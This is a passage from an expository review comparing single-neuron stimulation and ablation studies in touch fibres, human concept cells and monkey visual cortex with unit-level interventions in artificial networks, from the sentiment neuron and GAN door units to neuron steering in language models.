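Several early studies found that stimulating single SA-II fibres produced no consistent sensation. Vallbo and colleagues obtained sensations from four of these fibres, but the volunteers' ratings ranged from completely unnatural to almost natural. All the sensations covered a large area, about 36 square millimetres, with diffuse edges. A later group stimulated 18 SA-II fibres and got a sensation from only four. The usual conclusion was that activity in one SA-II fibre does not produce a clear feeling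 of touch.

Watkins and colleagues found 18 SA-II fibres, in 12 people, that produced a sensation when stimulated. The volunteers described a single area of pressure, light touch or squeezing, typically oval and about 8 millimetres across. Most rated it completely or almost natural, and several said it felt like someone else's finger pushing on their skin. Stimulating 24 SA-I fibres produced clearly different sensations. Most were less than a millimetre across, and people compared them to a sharp pencil, a pinch or something pulling from inside.

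It isn't clear why earlier studies missed this. Watkins and colleagues used different electrodes and a different form of current, either of which might matter. They also point out that when a volunteer feels nothing, the fibre may have fired without the volunteer noticing, or the current may have failed to excite it. Some earlier experimenters also did not always test SA-II fibres, because they expected no sensation from them. In the last of their three series of experiments, Watkins and colleagues tested every fibre they found. Six of 14 SA-II fibres gave a sensation in the right place, almost the same proportion as for the other types (40 of 90).

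### Evidence that only one fibre fired

The volunteers' reports matter here only if the current excited a single fibre, and the experimenter usually can't see whether it did. One argument that it did is that, as the current rises from zero in tiny steps, the whole sensation appears at once, and a little more current doesn't make it stronger. A single fibre should behave this way because its spikes are all much alike, so a stronger pulse can't produce a bigger one. More pulses per second do make the sensation from an SA-II fibre more intense, up to about 150 per second in the five fibres that Watkins and colleagues tested beyond that rate.

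The location of the sensation also suggests that the current excited the intended fibre. Watkins and colleagues alternated the current with touches from a thin wooden stick at the most sensitive point of the receptive field, and kept only fibres for which the two sensations coincided or lay within a few millimetres of each other. Fibres that lie side by side in the nerve do not usually serve neighbouring skin, and when experimenters raise the current further, one or two extra sensations appear, usually well away from the first. If the current had excited the wrong fibre, the volunteer would therefore probably have felt a touch somewhere else. A match is still not conclusive at a fingertip, where Johansson and Vallbo estimate that the receptive fields of about 20 FA-I fibres overlap, so a different fibre could produce a touch in nearly the same place.

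That often happens. Only 46 of the 104 fibres in the last series gave a matching sensation. In the other cases, the current presumably excited a different fibre or none. Discarding these cases is reasonable if the only criterion is location, but Watkins and colleagues also required the quality of the sensation to fit the fibre. They kept a fast-adapting fibre only if the sensation pulsed or vibrated, and a slowly adapting fibre only if it was steady. The selection rule therefore produced some of the agreement between fibre type and sensation in their data. It can't explain why sensations from SA-I and SA-II fibres differed in size and feel, since both types had to produce a steady sensation, so that difference is the more convincing result.

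As a direct check, Ochoa and Torebjörk placed a second electrode elsewhere along the same nerve to record the spike that the first electrode evoked. Getting both electrodes next to the same fibre is so difficult that Watkins and colleagues consider the method impractical for routine use.

### Why one touch fibre can matter so much

Johansson and Vallbo report that a single spike in a single FA-I fibre is often enough for a person to feel something. Experimenters have shown this with electrical stimulation and with very light touches to the skin. At the fingertips, the faintest touch a person can detect is about as strong as the faintest touch that makes an FA-I fibre fire, so in ordinary life the brain sometimes has to detect a touch from one spike in one fibre. Stimulating the fibre therefore need not take the nervous system outside its natural range.

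Most touch fibres are silent when nothing is touching the hand, so one spike stands out. In the cortex, the effect of an added spike is easily lost among those of many others. An FA-I fibre in the fingertip usually fires because something has moved its patch of skin, so the brain can safely treat each spike as a touch there. A cortical cell, by contrast, receives input from a great many other cells and may fire for reasons unrelated to touch.

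Being close to the skin isn't the whole explanation. Rats did not notice extra spikes in one cell of the thalamus, which is nearer to the skin than the cortex is. Among touch fibres, the effect also depends on where the fibre comes from. In the centre of the palm, a touch has to be considerably stronger than the FA-I threshold before a person feels it, and Johansson and Vallbo suspect that processing in the brain sets the limit. FA-II fibres seem to need a series of spikes wherever they are. Watkins and colleagues tested five SA-II fibres with ever shorter trains of pulses. Before the volunteer reliably felt anything, four of the fibres needed four pulses, spread over 60 milliseconds, and the fifth needed 11 pulses.

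So activating one touch fibre can be sufficient to make an awake, attentive person feel a touch. Any one fibre is unlikely to be necessary, at least at a fingertip, where receptive fields overlap so much that many other fibres would still respond to the same contact if one were lost.

Equivalence is harder to judge. The sensations are often natural and in the right place, but an ordinary touch excites many fibres of several types, and an SA-II fibre normally responds to more than pressure. Johansson and Vallbo found that 94% of SA-II fibres respond when the hand or fingers move, and many keep firing at a rate that depends on the joint's position. Many SA-II fibres also respond best to stretch in one direction. Yet none of the volunteers in the 2022 experiments felt a joint move, and only one felt a pull in a particular direction. Watkins and colleagues suggest that the brain needs the combined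 activity of many SA-II fibres to work out movement or direction. If so, stimulating one fibre reproduces only part of what that fibre normally helps a person to feel.

Exciting more fibres with the same electrode does not fix this. At higher currents, people usually report pain or pins and needles, because the current makes different types of fibre fire in synchrony, which no object pressing on the skin would do.

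### Cells that respond to one person

Concept cells lie much further along the pathway than touch fibres, in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming memories. Some people with drug-resistant epilepsy have electrodes implanted there for clinical reasons. With suitable equipment, researchers can use the same electrodes to record the spikes of single cells while the patient looks at pictures.

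In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported the most famous of these cells. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* recounts that it fired in response to each of seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but not to 80 other pictures of celebrities, animals and places. In later experiments, the researchers tested each concept with three pictures and with the written and spoken name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes their description of a cell that fired to all three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to both forms of her name. Another cell did the same for Saddam Hussein. A written name looks nothing like a face, so these cells can't be responding to a shape that all the stimuli share.

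The cells do not exactly match the people they are nicknamed after. The Winfrey cell also fired, though less, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. The Aniston cell did not respond to pictures of Aniston beside her former husband, Brad Pitt, but did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, only 86 of the 314 cells that responded to a single picture also responded to the written name.

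Concept cells can also fire when the person or thing is not in view. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) recorded 61 of them in 12 patients who were comparing pictures (*Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*). Thirty-three fired, after a delay, in response to a picture of something else, but only when the task required the patient to compare it with the cell's own concept. The firing seems to follow what the patient is thinking about, at least in this task, which fits the common view that the cells serve memory more than vision. Their typical response time of about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears also fits this view.

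### How many cells share a concept?

In the 1960s, Jerome Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical neuron that responds to the sight of one's grandmother. Jerzy Konorski proposed something similar at about the same time, but allowed that a group of cells might respond rather than just one. In 1972, Horace Barlow proposed that what a person perceives at any moment corresponds to activity in a small number of cells, out of a very large number that could have been active. In his view, each active cell represents something definite, but several are needed to represent a whole scene.

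The recordings themselves are good evidence against the idea that each person has only one cell. Suppose that a region has N cells, that K of them respond to any given person, and that an experimenter records n cells while showing pictures of s people. The expected number of matches is

n × s × K / N

As an illustration with round numbers, an experimenter might record 100 of a region's 10 million cells while showing each patient pictures of 100 people. If each person in the pictures had a single dedicated cell, the experimenter would expect one match per thousand patients. An average of one match per patient would require about 1,000 cells for each person. Researchers regularly find such cells, so unless they have been extraordinarily lucky, many cells must respond to each concept. The calculation may overestimate the number for an average concept if the pictures show people whom the patient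 knows especially well.

The same reasoning suggests that a cell responds to more than one concept. Nobody can show a patient everything the patient knows about, so a cell that responds to one picture out of 100 might respond to many others outside the set. The sleep study adds that any silent cell might have turned out to be a concept cell if the experimenters had shown the right picture. *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that the brain makes wide use of grandmother cells, but recording a cell's responses to a limited set of pictures can't settle whether it has only one meaning.

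*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes how a group of concept cells might work together. A photograph of a person activates some cells in the group, and the person's name activates others. Either subset then activates the rest of the group, which is the same kind of pattern completion that Carrillo-Reid and colleagues looked for in mice.

None of these experiments forced a concept cell to fire, so they don't show whether activating one is enough to evoke the concept. They do show that the cells are selective, and the correlation between their firing and what the patient is thinking about makes it plausible that they take part in the thought. On the pattern-completion account, stimulating one cell might bring Jennifer Aniston to mind if that cell can recruit its group. That would be remarkable, since even two well-chosen cells in mouse visual cortex rarely recalled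 their group when the screen was blank. If the cell can't recruit the others, the patient would probably notice nothing.

Even a successful experiment might be hard to interpret. If a cell responds to both Aniston and Kudrow, forcing it to fire might bring to mind either woman or the series in which they both appeared. Several cells with different combinations of responses could narrow down the possibilities. The results of Bausch and colleagues also suggest that the patient might *think* of Aniston without seeing her, so an experimenter who asked only "Do you see anything?" could miss the effect.

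### Shifting a judgement about motion

Ordinary electrodes, which excite many cells at once, are much more likely than single-cell methods to change what an animal does. In 1990, Daniel Salzman and colleagues reported that a weak current in a motion-sensitive part of the visual cortex could shift a monkey's judgement of which way a cloud of dots was moving. Neighbouring cells there tend to respond to similar directions of motion. Stimulating a cluster that responded to upward motion, for example, made the monkey more likely to answer "up".

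The monkey's choices in a task of this kind usually follow an S-shaped curve, which a simple formula can describe:

P(answers "up") = 1 / (1 + e^−(kc + b))

Here c is the percentage of dots moving up minus the percentage moving down, k measures how sensitive the monkey is to the dots, and b measures how strongly the stimulation pushes the monkey toward answering "up". Suppose that k is 0.1 and that stimulation raises b from 0 to 1. The chance of answering "up" then rises from 50% to 73% when c is 0, but only from 95% to 98% when c is 30. In this example, the current has the same effect on the monkey's answers as an extra ten percentage points of upward motion.

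*Microstimulation of Neurons Distinguishes Neural Contribution to Perception* (2004) describes an experiment by Gregory DeAngelis and William Newsome and makes the same comparison with added dots. The current helped monkeys when the real dots moved in the direction that the stimulated cells responded to best, and misled them when the dots moved in the opposite direction.

Many of these cells also respond to depth, which the monkeys could ignore in this task. DeAngelis and Newsome therefore compared sites where the cells were tuned only to direction with sites where they were tuned to both direction and depth. In two of their three monkeys, stimulation had a significant effect only at the direction-only sites. The cells at the other sites also carried information about direction, but these two monkeys apparently didn't use it. Stimulation affected the third monkey at both kinds of site. This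 monkey was also the best at the task, perhaps because it used information from both.

This is unusually clear evidence, though from only three monkeys, that cells selective for a stimulus do not necessarily contribute to a task that uses it. Cells that respond similarly to motion can contribute in one animal and not in another, depending on how each learned the task.

The experiment also can't show what the monkeys saw. Adding 1 to b could mean that more of the dots seemed to be going up. It could equally mean that the dots looked the same but the monkey, which had to choose an answer on every trial, was more inclined to answer "up". At the few depth-tuned sites that did affect behaviour, the size of the effect depended on how well the depth of the dots matched the depth that the cells responded to best. This favours a change in what the monkey saw, because a simple inclination to give one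 answer shouldn't depend on depth, which was irrelevant to the answer.

### Changing a face and evoking one

Faces are closer than moving dots to what people usually mean by a concept. In 2006, Arash Afraz and colleagues trained monkeys to say whether a noisy picture showed a face. Stimulating clusters of face-selective cells made the monkeys more likely to choose "face". As with the dots, the current biased a choice between two answers about a picture already on the screen, so the result doesn't show that the monkeys saw a face that wasn't there.

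People can describe how stimulation changes what they see. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues reported on a patient with electrodes over face-selective areas on the underside of the brain. While he looked at Parvizi, they passed current through the electrodes, and he said that Parvizi's face had changed into somebody else's. This shows more than a bias in choosing between two answers, because the patient described how the face looked. But the current distorted a real face he was already looking at. It would be a stronger result to produce a face when none was in view, and stronger still to produce a particular person.

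Stimulating the primary visual cortex produces a perception without an external stimulus, but only of a flash. Stimulating a single touch fibre does better on this measure than either kind of cortical stimulation. In the 2022 experiments, most volunteers described a gentle, natural pressure on skin that nothing was pressing. However, a touch on one patch of skin is far simpler to reproduce than a face, and the fibre normally carries signals about that touch.

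## The sentiment neuron and object units in earlier artificial networks

Between 2017 and 2021, several groups overwrote the activations of units in artificial networks to test whether units that respond to a recognisable thing, such as praise, beds or doors, also affect what the network does with it. These networks are small and old by today's standards, but later work on language models built on the experiments.

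### One unit that tracked sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte of text, which in English is usually one character. The network was a type of LSTM, a design that transformers have since largely replaced. It read text one byte at a time and kept a running state of 4,096 numbers, called units. A unit can hold its value over many characters and also influences the next update of all the other units.

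After training, the team fitted a simple classifier to the network's state at the end of each review to judge whether the review was positive or negative. The classifier gives each unit a weight and adds up the results, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a blog post about the work, reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one of them was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB film reviews, a cut-off on this unit's value classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. The unit's value changed sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", and often shifted again at the end of a sentence.

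The team then had the network write reviews with the unit held at +1 or −1 for every character. They printed five random samples for each value, which are mostly praise at +1 ("Best hammock ever!") and mostly complaints at −1. Some of the −1 samples also contain praise. One opens with "Great little item" and then complains about attaching it to a crib. Radford and colleagues suggest that the praise in these samples may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

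So the unit appears to be sufficient in context to set the tone of a review, though ten printed samples don't show how reliably. The context mattered a lot, because a network trained only on product reviews would have written one anyway. The intervention was also unnatural in that the team held the unit at one extreme throughout, whereas in ordinary text it rises and falls as the review goes on.

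### Deleting the sentiment unit

Since one unit did almost as well as all 4,096, Radford and colleagues inferred that it held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested this by training new classifiers with and without the unit. The table gives the percentage of reviews each classifier got right.

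| Units the classifier could use | Stanford film-review sentences | Rotten Tomatoes short reviews | Amazon customer reviews | IMDB full-length reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| all except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and on the Stanford sentences accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. The inference from the 2017 result was therefore wrong. Other units held much of the same information, so adding them to the sentiment unit improved accuracy little.

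But this experiment does not show that the network does not need the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's input. The unit still influenced the others while the network read each review, so they may have got some of their information about sentiment from it. Each new classifier could also learn to compensate for the missing unit. To test whether the network needs the unit for writing, a researcher could hold the unit at a neutral value while the network continues a very positive review, then check whether the continuation is still positive. Neither paper reports such a test.

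Donnelly and Roegiest also found evidence that the network's final state depends heavily on the last few words, which is a reason to doubt that it measures the sentiment of a whole review. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, about the same as guessing. This result fits Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment.

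### Does a selective unit matter more to an image classifier?

Most image networks of this period were convolutional. They test for each small pattern at every position in a picture, producing one grid of activations per pattern. Researchers usually count the whole grid as one unit, so ablating a unit means setting every activation in its grid to zero.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of picture matter more than units that respond to many. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

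(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ₂ is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. A unit that is active only for cats scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed on new pictures. In a small network that read handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage from removing it (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers. In a much larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. They warned that studying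 a network's most selective units may be a misleading way to understand it.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated this kind of experiment and measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, because those two losses come to about a tenth of a point when averaged over 365 classes. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

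The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some large losses by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this well by removing random directions, each a mixture of many units, and again recording the worst-hit class. Removing single units damaged particular classes more than removing random directions, and the classes that suffered most matched what the units responded to. More selective units caused larger losses in the worst-hit class, though selectivity still didn't predict the loss in overall accuracy. The two studies agree on the data, and the second shows that overall accuracy was a poor measure of what a selective unit does.

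Even so, the network recognised many bedrooms without the bed unit, so the unit contributes to recognising them but is not necessary. Removing more units has a much larger effect. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units barely changed accuracy.

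In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended this to a larger place classifier. They tested how well it could tell ski resorts from other places, where guessing scores 50%, and changed only the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| none | 81.4% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% |
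| the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results for the other 364 classes were similar, with a different 20 units for each class. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on one set of pictures and measured the damage on another, so the results don't just reflect chance patterns in the first set. Together, the 20 units are close to necessary for recognising their class, and nearly sufficient when the other 492 are removed. As with the language models in which researchers silenced nearly all the neurons, this doesn't show that forcing the units on would make the network recognise a ski resort when there isn't one in the picture.

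How much a class depends on one unit also varies with training. Zhou and colleagues retrained their network with dropout, a method that switches off a random half of a layer's units at each training step. Removing any one unit from that layer then did much less damage to the class it affected most, presumably because the network had learned to spread the information across more units.

Ablating units in a trained network also can't show whether the network needed selective units to learn. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. The networks did not need to learn selective units, and some performed better without them. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units matter for learning in the first few passes through the training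 data. A unit could therefore help a network learn a class but no longer be needed afterwards.

Later work also cast doubt on labels such as "bed unit". Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found that many units in an image classifier respond to one coherent idea, but that others respond to several unrelated things. Removing a unit that responds to several things would affect all of them. Partly for this reason, many researchers now study combinations of neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for both single neurons and combinations.

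### Adding doors and removing trees

An image generator is better for testing whether units can produce an object, because its output is a picture. Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. A GAN is trained to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs. This one was trained on photographs of church exteriors.

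The team first looked for units in a middle layer whose active areas matched the trees in the finished pictures. The layer had 512 units, each an 8-by-8 grid covering the picture. Setting the 20 best-matching units to zero reduced tree area by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The pictures still looked realistic, and where a tree had hidden part of a building, the generator filled in walls and windows.

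To add doors, the researchers turned on the 20 units that best matched doors, one location at a time. They set each unit to a level it exceeds only 1% of the time, which is high but within its natural range. When the location was on a building, a door usually appeared, in a size and style that suited the building. This worked best where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, setting the units to the same levels almost never produced a door.

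The likely reason is that the later layers also receive values from other units. At a location in the sky, the other 492 units keep the values they had for sky, and so do all the units at neighbouring locations. The later layers combine all these values, and they learned to do so from photographs in which doors are set into walls. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by much the same team, measured how the change grew from layer to layer and found that it peaked in the twelfth. In the last layer traced, the change was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. The suppression therefore happens somewhere after the forced units, but the team could not say how the later layers do it.

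So activating the door units is sufficient to produce a door only in a suitable context, which includes a wall. This does not necessarily count against equivalence, because doors normally appear only in buildings, just as the cricket steers away from ultrasound only in flight.

Some objects are easier to remove than others. In a generator of conference rooms, Bau and colleagues removed most of the people, curtains and windows by setting 20 units to zero for each type of object. Doing the same for tables and chairs made them smaller or sparser but rarely eliminated them. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The team suspect that some objects are optional to a generator, while others are part of what defines the scene. A simpler possibility is that 20 units were too few, since a generator of dining rooms had 31 units that matched tables or parts of tables,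 and a generator of living rooms had 65 that matched sofas.

These results are for sets of 20 units, which the team used because they had found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. One unit in a generator of kitchen pictures was usually more active when the picture contained a large window, but the generator also drew large windows when the unit was inactive. The unit is therefore selective for windows but not necessary for them.

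### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons behind facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin" in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

They gave each neuron a score for each question. Starting with the neuron at zero, they raised it to its actual value in 20 small steps, measured at each step how fast the probability of the right answer was changing, and added up the changes. Since only one neuron moves, the total is approximately

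P(right answer | neuron at its actual value) − P(right answer | neuron at zero)

which is simply the effect of ablating that neuron alone. For each fact, they kept neurons that scored highly on most of about nine differently worded questions. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That number is not a discovery about BERT, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their cut-off until the average fell between two and five.

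Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. These changes are relative, so a probability of 50% would become about 35% or 66%. When Dai and colleagues chose the most active neurons instead, both interventions changed the probability by less than 2%. The scoring method had already selected neurons whose removal lowers the probability, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The doubling result is more informative because the selection never raised a neuron above its normal value. The model kept most of its probability for the right answer without these neurons, so they take part in recalling the fact but are not necessary for it.

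The neurons seem sensitive to what a sentence states about its subject. The pair for Ireland's capital averaged 6.36 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, but only 1.27 on one that called it an iconic destination. However, two facts of the same type, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none. Some of these neurons may therefore respond more to the idea of a capital city than to Dublin.

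Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing the fixed vector v that each neuron adds to the stream when it is active:

new v = v − t + 8t′

Here t and t′ are the model's vectors for the old answer and the new one. Editing about four neurons per fact changed the model's answer in 48.5% of cases, and the intended new answer came first in 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. Setting v to zero for 20 neurons was meant to erase a whole type of fact. For places of birth, it roughly halved the typical probability of the right answer, which weakened those facts but did not erase them. Other types of fact were almost unchanged.

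In 2024, Niu and colleagues objected that changing how a model words a fact is not the same as changing its knowledge of the fact. The editing formula supports this objection because it writes the new answer's vector, scaled up eightfold, into neurons that are already active when the question comes up. This would tend to push the model towards that word whether or not the neurons had stored the fact. Editing random neurons may have failed partly because they were less active on those questions.

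A real change in knowledge should also affect related answers. If an edit makes BERT complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Cork", the model should also name Ireland when asked which country has Cork as its capital, and should place the Irish parliament in Cork. Dai and colleagues tested only fill-in-the-blank questions with one-word answers, and they acknowledge that whether the model can use its stored facts more generally, for example in reasoning, remains an open question.

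## Turning single neurons up and down in language models

Since Dai and colleagues' work on BERT, researchers have changed single neurons in models that write whole answers. Changing one neuron can affect the language of a reply, the operation used in a calculation or a recommendation to buy a stock. Most of these models have 2 billion to 24 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, so the results may not carry over to them.

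### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that carry out these steps. They gave each feed-forward neuron an attribution score by multiplying its activation by an estimate of how much a small change in that activation would affect the model's five most likely next tokens. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons scored highly.

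An earlier project had automatically generated a short description of what activates each neuron. Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the categories that another team had found in a different model in 2025. Arora and colleagues knew about that result when they sorted the neurons, which makes the match less impressive.

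The team then multiplied all the activations in a group by a single number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

They also tested a single neuron, L23/N8079 (neuron 8,079 in layer 23), which had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. According to its description, it responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. On 50 questions like the Dallas one, the team multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25. In most of the questions, this could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The flip presumably came from turning the neuron down, since its group is supposed to favour capitals.

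The question never mentions Texas, so when the model wrongly answers "Texas", it must still have identified the state Dallas is in and failed only to get from the state to its capital. The neuron therefore has a causal role in that step, at least on the questions where the answer flipped.

L23/N8079 affects how the model completes a task that is already under way, but this doesn't make the neuron the concept "capital". The question already asks for a capital, and the six neurons in the separate "capital" group seem to register that request. The experiment also couldn't have shown that L23/N8079 can start the task, because multiplying an activation only scales existing activity. If the neuron's activation is zero while the model reads a question about the longest river in Texas, doubling it still gives zero. A test of sufficiency would have to add activity during the river question and check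 whether the model named the capital instead.

An exploratory post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, describes about 20 hours of work on the same question in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. The author recorded the model's activations on a version of the question about San Francisco, where the answer is Sacramento, and copied some of them into the Dallas version. The probability of "Sacramento" rose from 0.07% to 15.4%, although "Austin" stayed slightly ahead. The post's summary attributes this to one neuron, but its detailed account describes changing several neurons at more than one position in the question. One of them accounted for 70–80% of the predicted effect, so it probably mattered a great deal, but the run didn't test it alone. In other runs, changing as few as five neurons made "Sacramento" the top answer.

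The author also varied the activation of a less influential neuron over a wide range. Adding between 0.25 and 2 slightly increased the lead of "Austin" over "the", a generic way to continue the sentence. Much larger changes in either direction sharply reduced that lead. An experimenter who tried only a large increase would have concluded that activating the neuron makes "Austin" less likely relative to "the".

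### Dose, control and collapse

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, proposes a common scale for such doses. The paper is a preprint, and its only author works for Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company.

Let r be the residual stream at some layer, with length R, and let v be the fixed vector that the neuron writes, with length V. Adding a dose t changes the stream to r + tv. In most models, this is the same as overwriting the neuron's activation h with h + t. Before a later layer reads the stream, the model rescales it to a standard length, which preserves only its direction. The effect of the dose therefore depends on how far it turns the stream towards v.

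Liu found that v is usually almost at right angles to r. The original stream and the added vector then form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, with lengths R and tV, and the new stream is the long side. The alignment of the new stream with v is the cosine of the angle between them:

alignment = tV / √(R² + t²V²) = g / √(1 + g²), with g = tV / R

Here g is the size of what the neuron adds relative to what was already in the stream. The alignment is 0 when the neuron adds nothing and approaches 1 as g grows. Measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places, which is unsurprising because the formula is just Pythagoras' theorem once v and r are at right angles.

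The model's behaviour flips at one point on this scale, the *trigger*, and its output degenerates into repetition or nonsense at another, the *collapse* point. A neuron can control the behaviour only if the trigger comes before the collapse point.

In an invented example, R is 100, V is 2, the behaviour flips at an alignment of 0.3, and the output collapses when g reaches 1.5. An alignment of 0.3 corresponds to g = 0.3 / √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.31, so the behaviour flips at a dose of 0.31 × 100 / 2, or about 16. The output collapses at a dose of 1.5 × 100 / 2, or 75.

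| Dose t | g | Alignment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | normal |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.30 | behaviour flips |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | flipped but still coherent |
| 75 | 1.50 | 0.83 | collapses |
| 150 | 3.00 | 0.95 | nonsense |

An experimenter would report that this neuron does nothing if they tried only a dose of 5, or that it breaks the model if they tried only 150. A neuron with V = 4 would flip the behaviour at a dose of 8 and collapse the output at about 38, so the same dose can lead to opposite conclusions about two neurons that differ only in the length of v.

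The collapse point in the example is realistic. Liu pushed 24 randomly chosen neurons in each of eight models and found average collapse points between g = 1.37 and g = 1.79 in seven of them. In the eighth, Gemma-3-4B, the output collapsed at g = 0.31. In the invented example, that would put collapse at a dose of 15.5, just before the behaviour flips, so no dose would give control. Liu attributes the early collapse to nearly all of the length of Gemma's stream lying along one dimension. The rest, which carries most of the useful information, is small and easy to overwhelm. Gemma-3 also rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the stream, so overwriting one activation may not deliver the intended dose.

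These doses are usually far outside the natural range. At a trigger of 0.3, one neuron adds a vector almost a third as long as the stream. Without intervention, the alignment is close to zero for nearly all the neurons Liu studied, including those chosen for responding to the relevant kind of prompt. A neuron may therefore control a behaviour through one of the dormant pathways that Grant and colleagues warned about.

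The theory would be more useful if it could predict which neurons give control, but the evidence that it can is weak. Liu predicted whether each of 15 neurons would allow coherent control, then tested them. Eleven predictions were right, but predicting control for every neuron would have got ten right. Liu acknowledges this and puts more weight on the predicted alignment at collapse, which was off by 0.14 on average. The trigger still has to be measured for each behaviour. All 15 neurons were related to safety behaviour, and several reports suggest that a model's refusal of harmful requests can depend on very few neurons.

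### A language switch and an arithmetic switch

The best evidence in Liu's paper comes from two harmless behaviours that a simple program can score. One involves neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B. With a suitable dose applied to this neuron, the model answered all 12 English test prompts in Chinese. It did so even when instructed to answer only in English.

At alignments between 0.30 and 0.70, the first token of the reply was already in the new language. At lower alignments the switch took longer, coming after 96 tokens at 0.20, and below about 0.18 it never happened. The alignment needed to trigger the switch therefore depends partly on how long the experimenter lets the model write.

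The other neuron, number 13,312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, turns addition into multiplication. When Liu pushed it past an alignment of about 0.3, the model began to answer sums with products, so that "7 + 8 =" would give 56. At about 0.75, the output began to break down. The product took about eight tokens to appear, and pushing the neuron harder did not make it appear sooner. The model multiplied even when the prompt included examples of addition.

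The dose is the same whatever the two numbers are, so the neuron can't be supplying the product. The rest of the model has to do the multiplication, much as the fly neuron DNp09 depends on the neurons it recruits to produce walking. Liu concludes that such a neuron selects a behaviour the network can already perform. The neuron is therefore sufficient to switch the operation when the prompt already contains a sum and the model can already multiply.

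For each switch, Liu also pushed ten other neurons from the same layer, chosen so that the same push would turn the stream equally far. None of them changed the language or the operation, so not every large push has the same effect as the switch. But ten neurons are a small sample of a layer that has thousands, and the true proportion that have this effect could still be as high as 28%.

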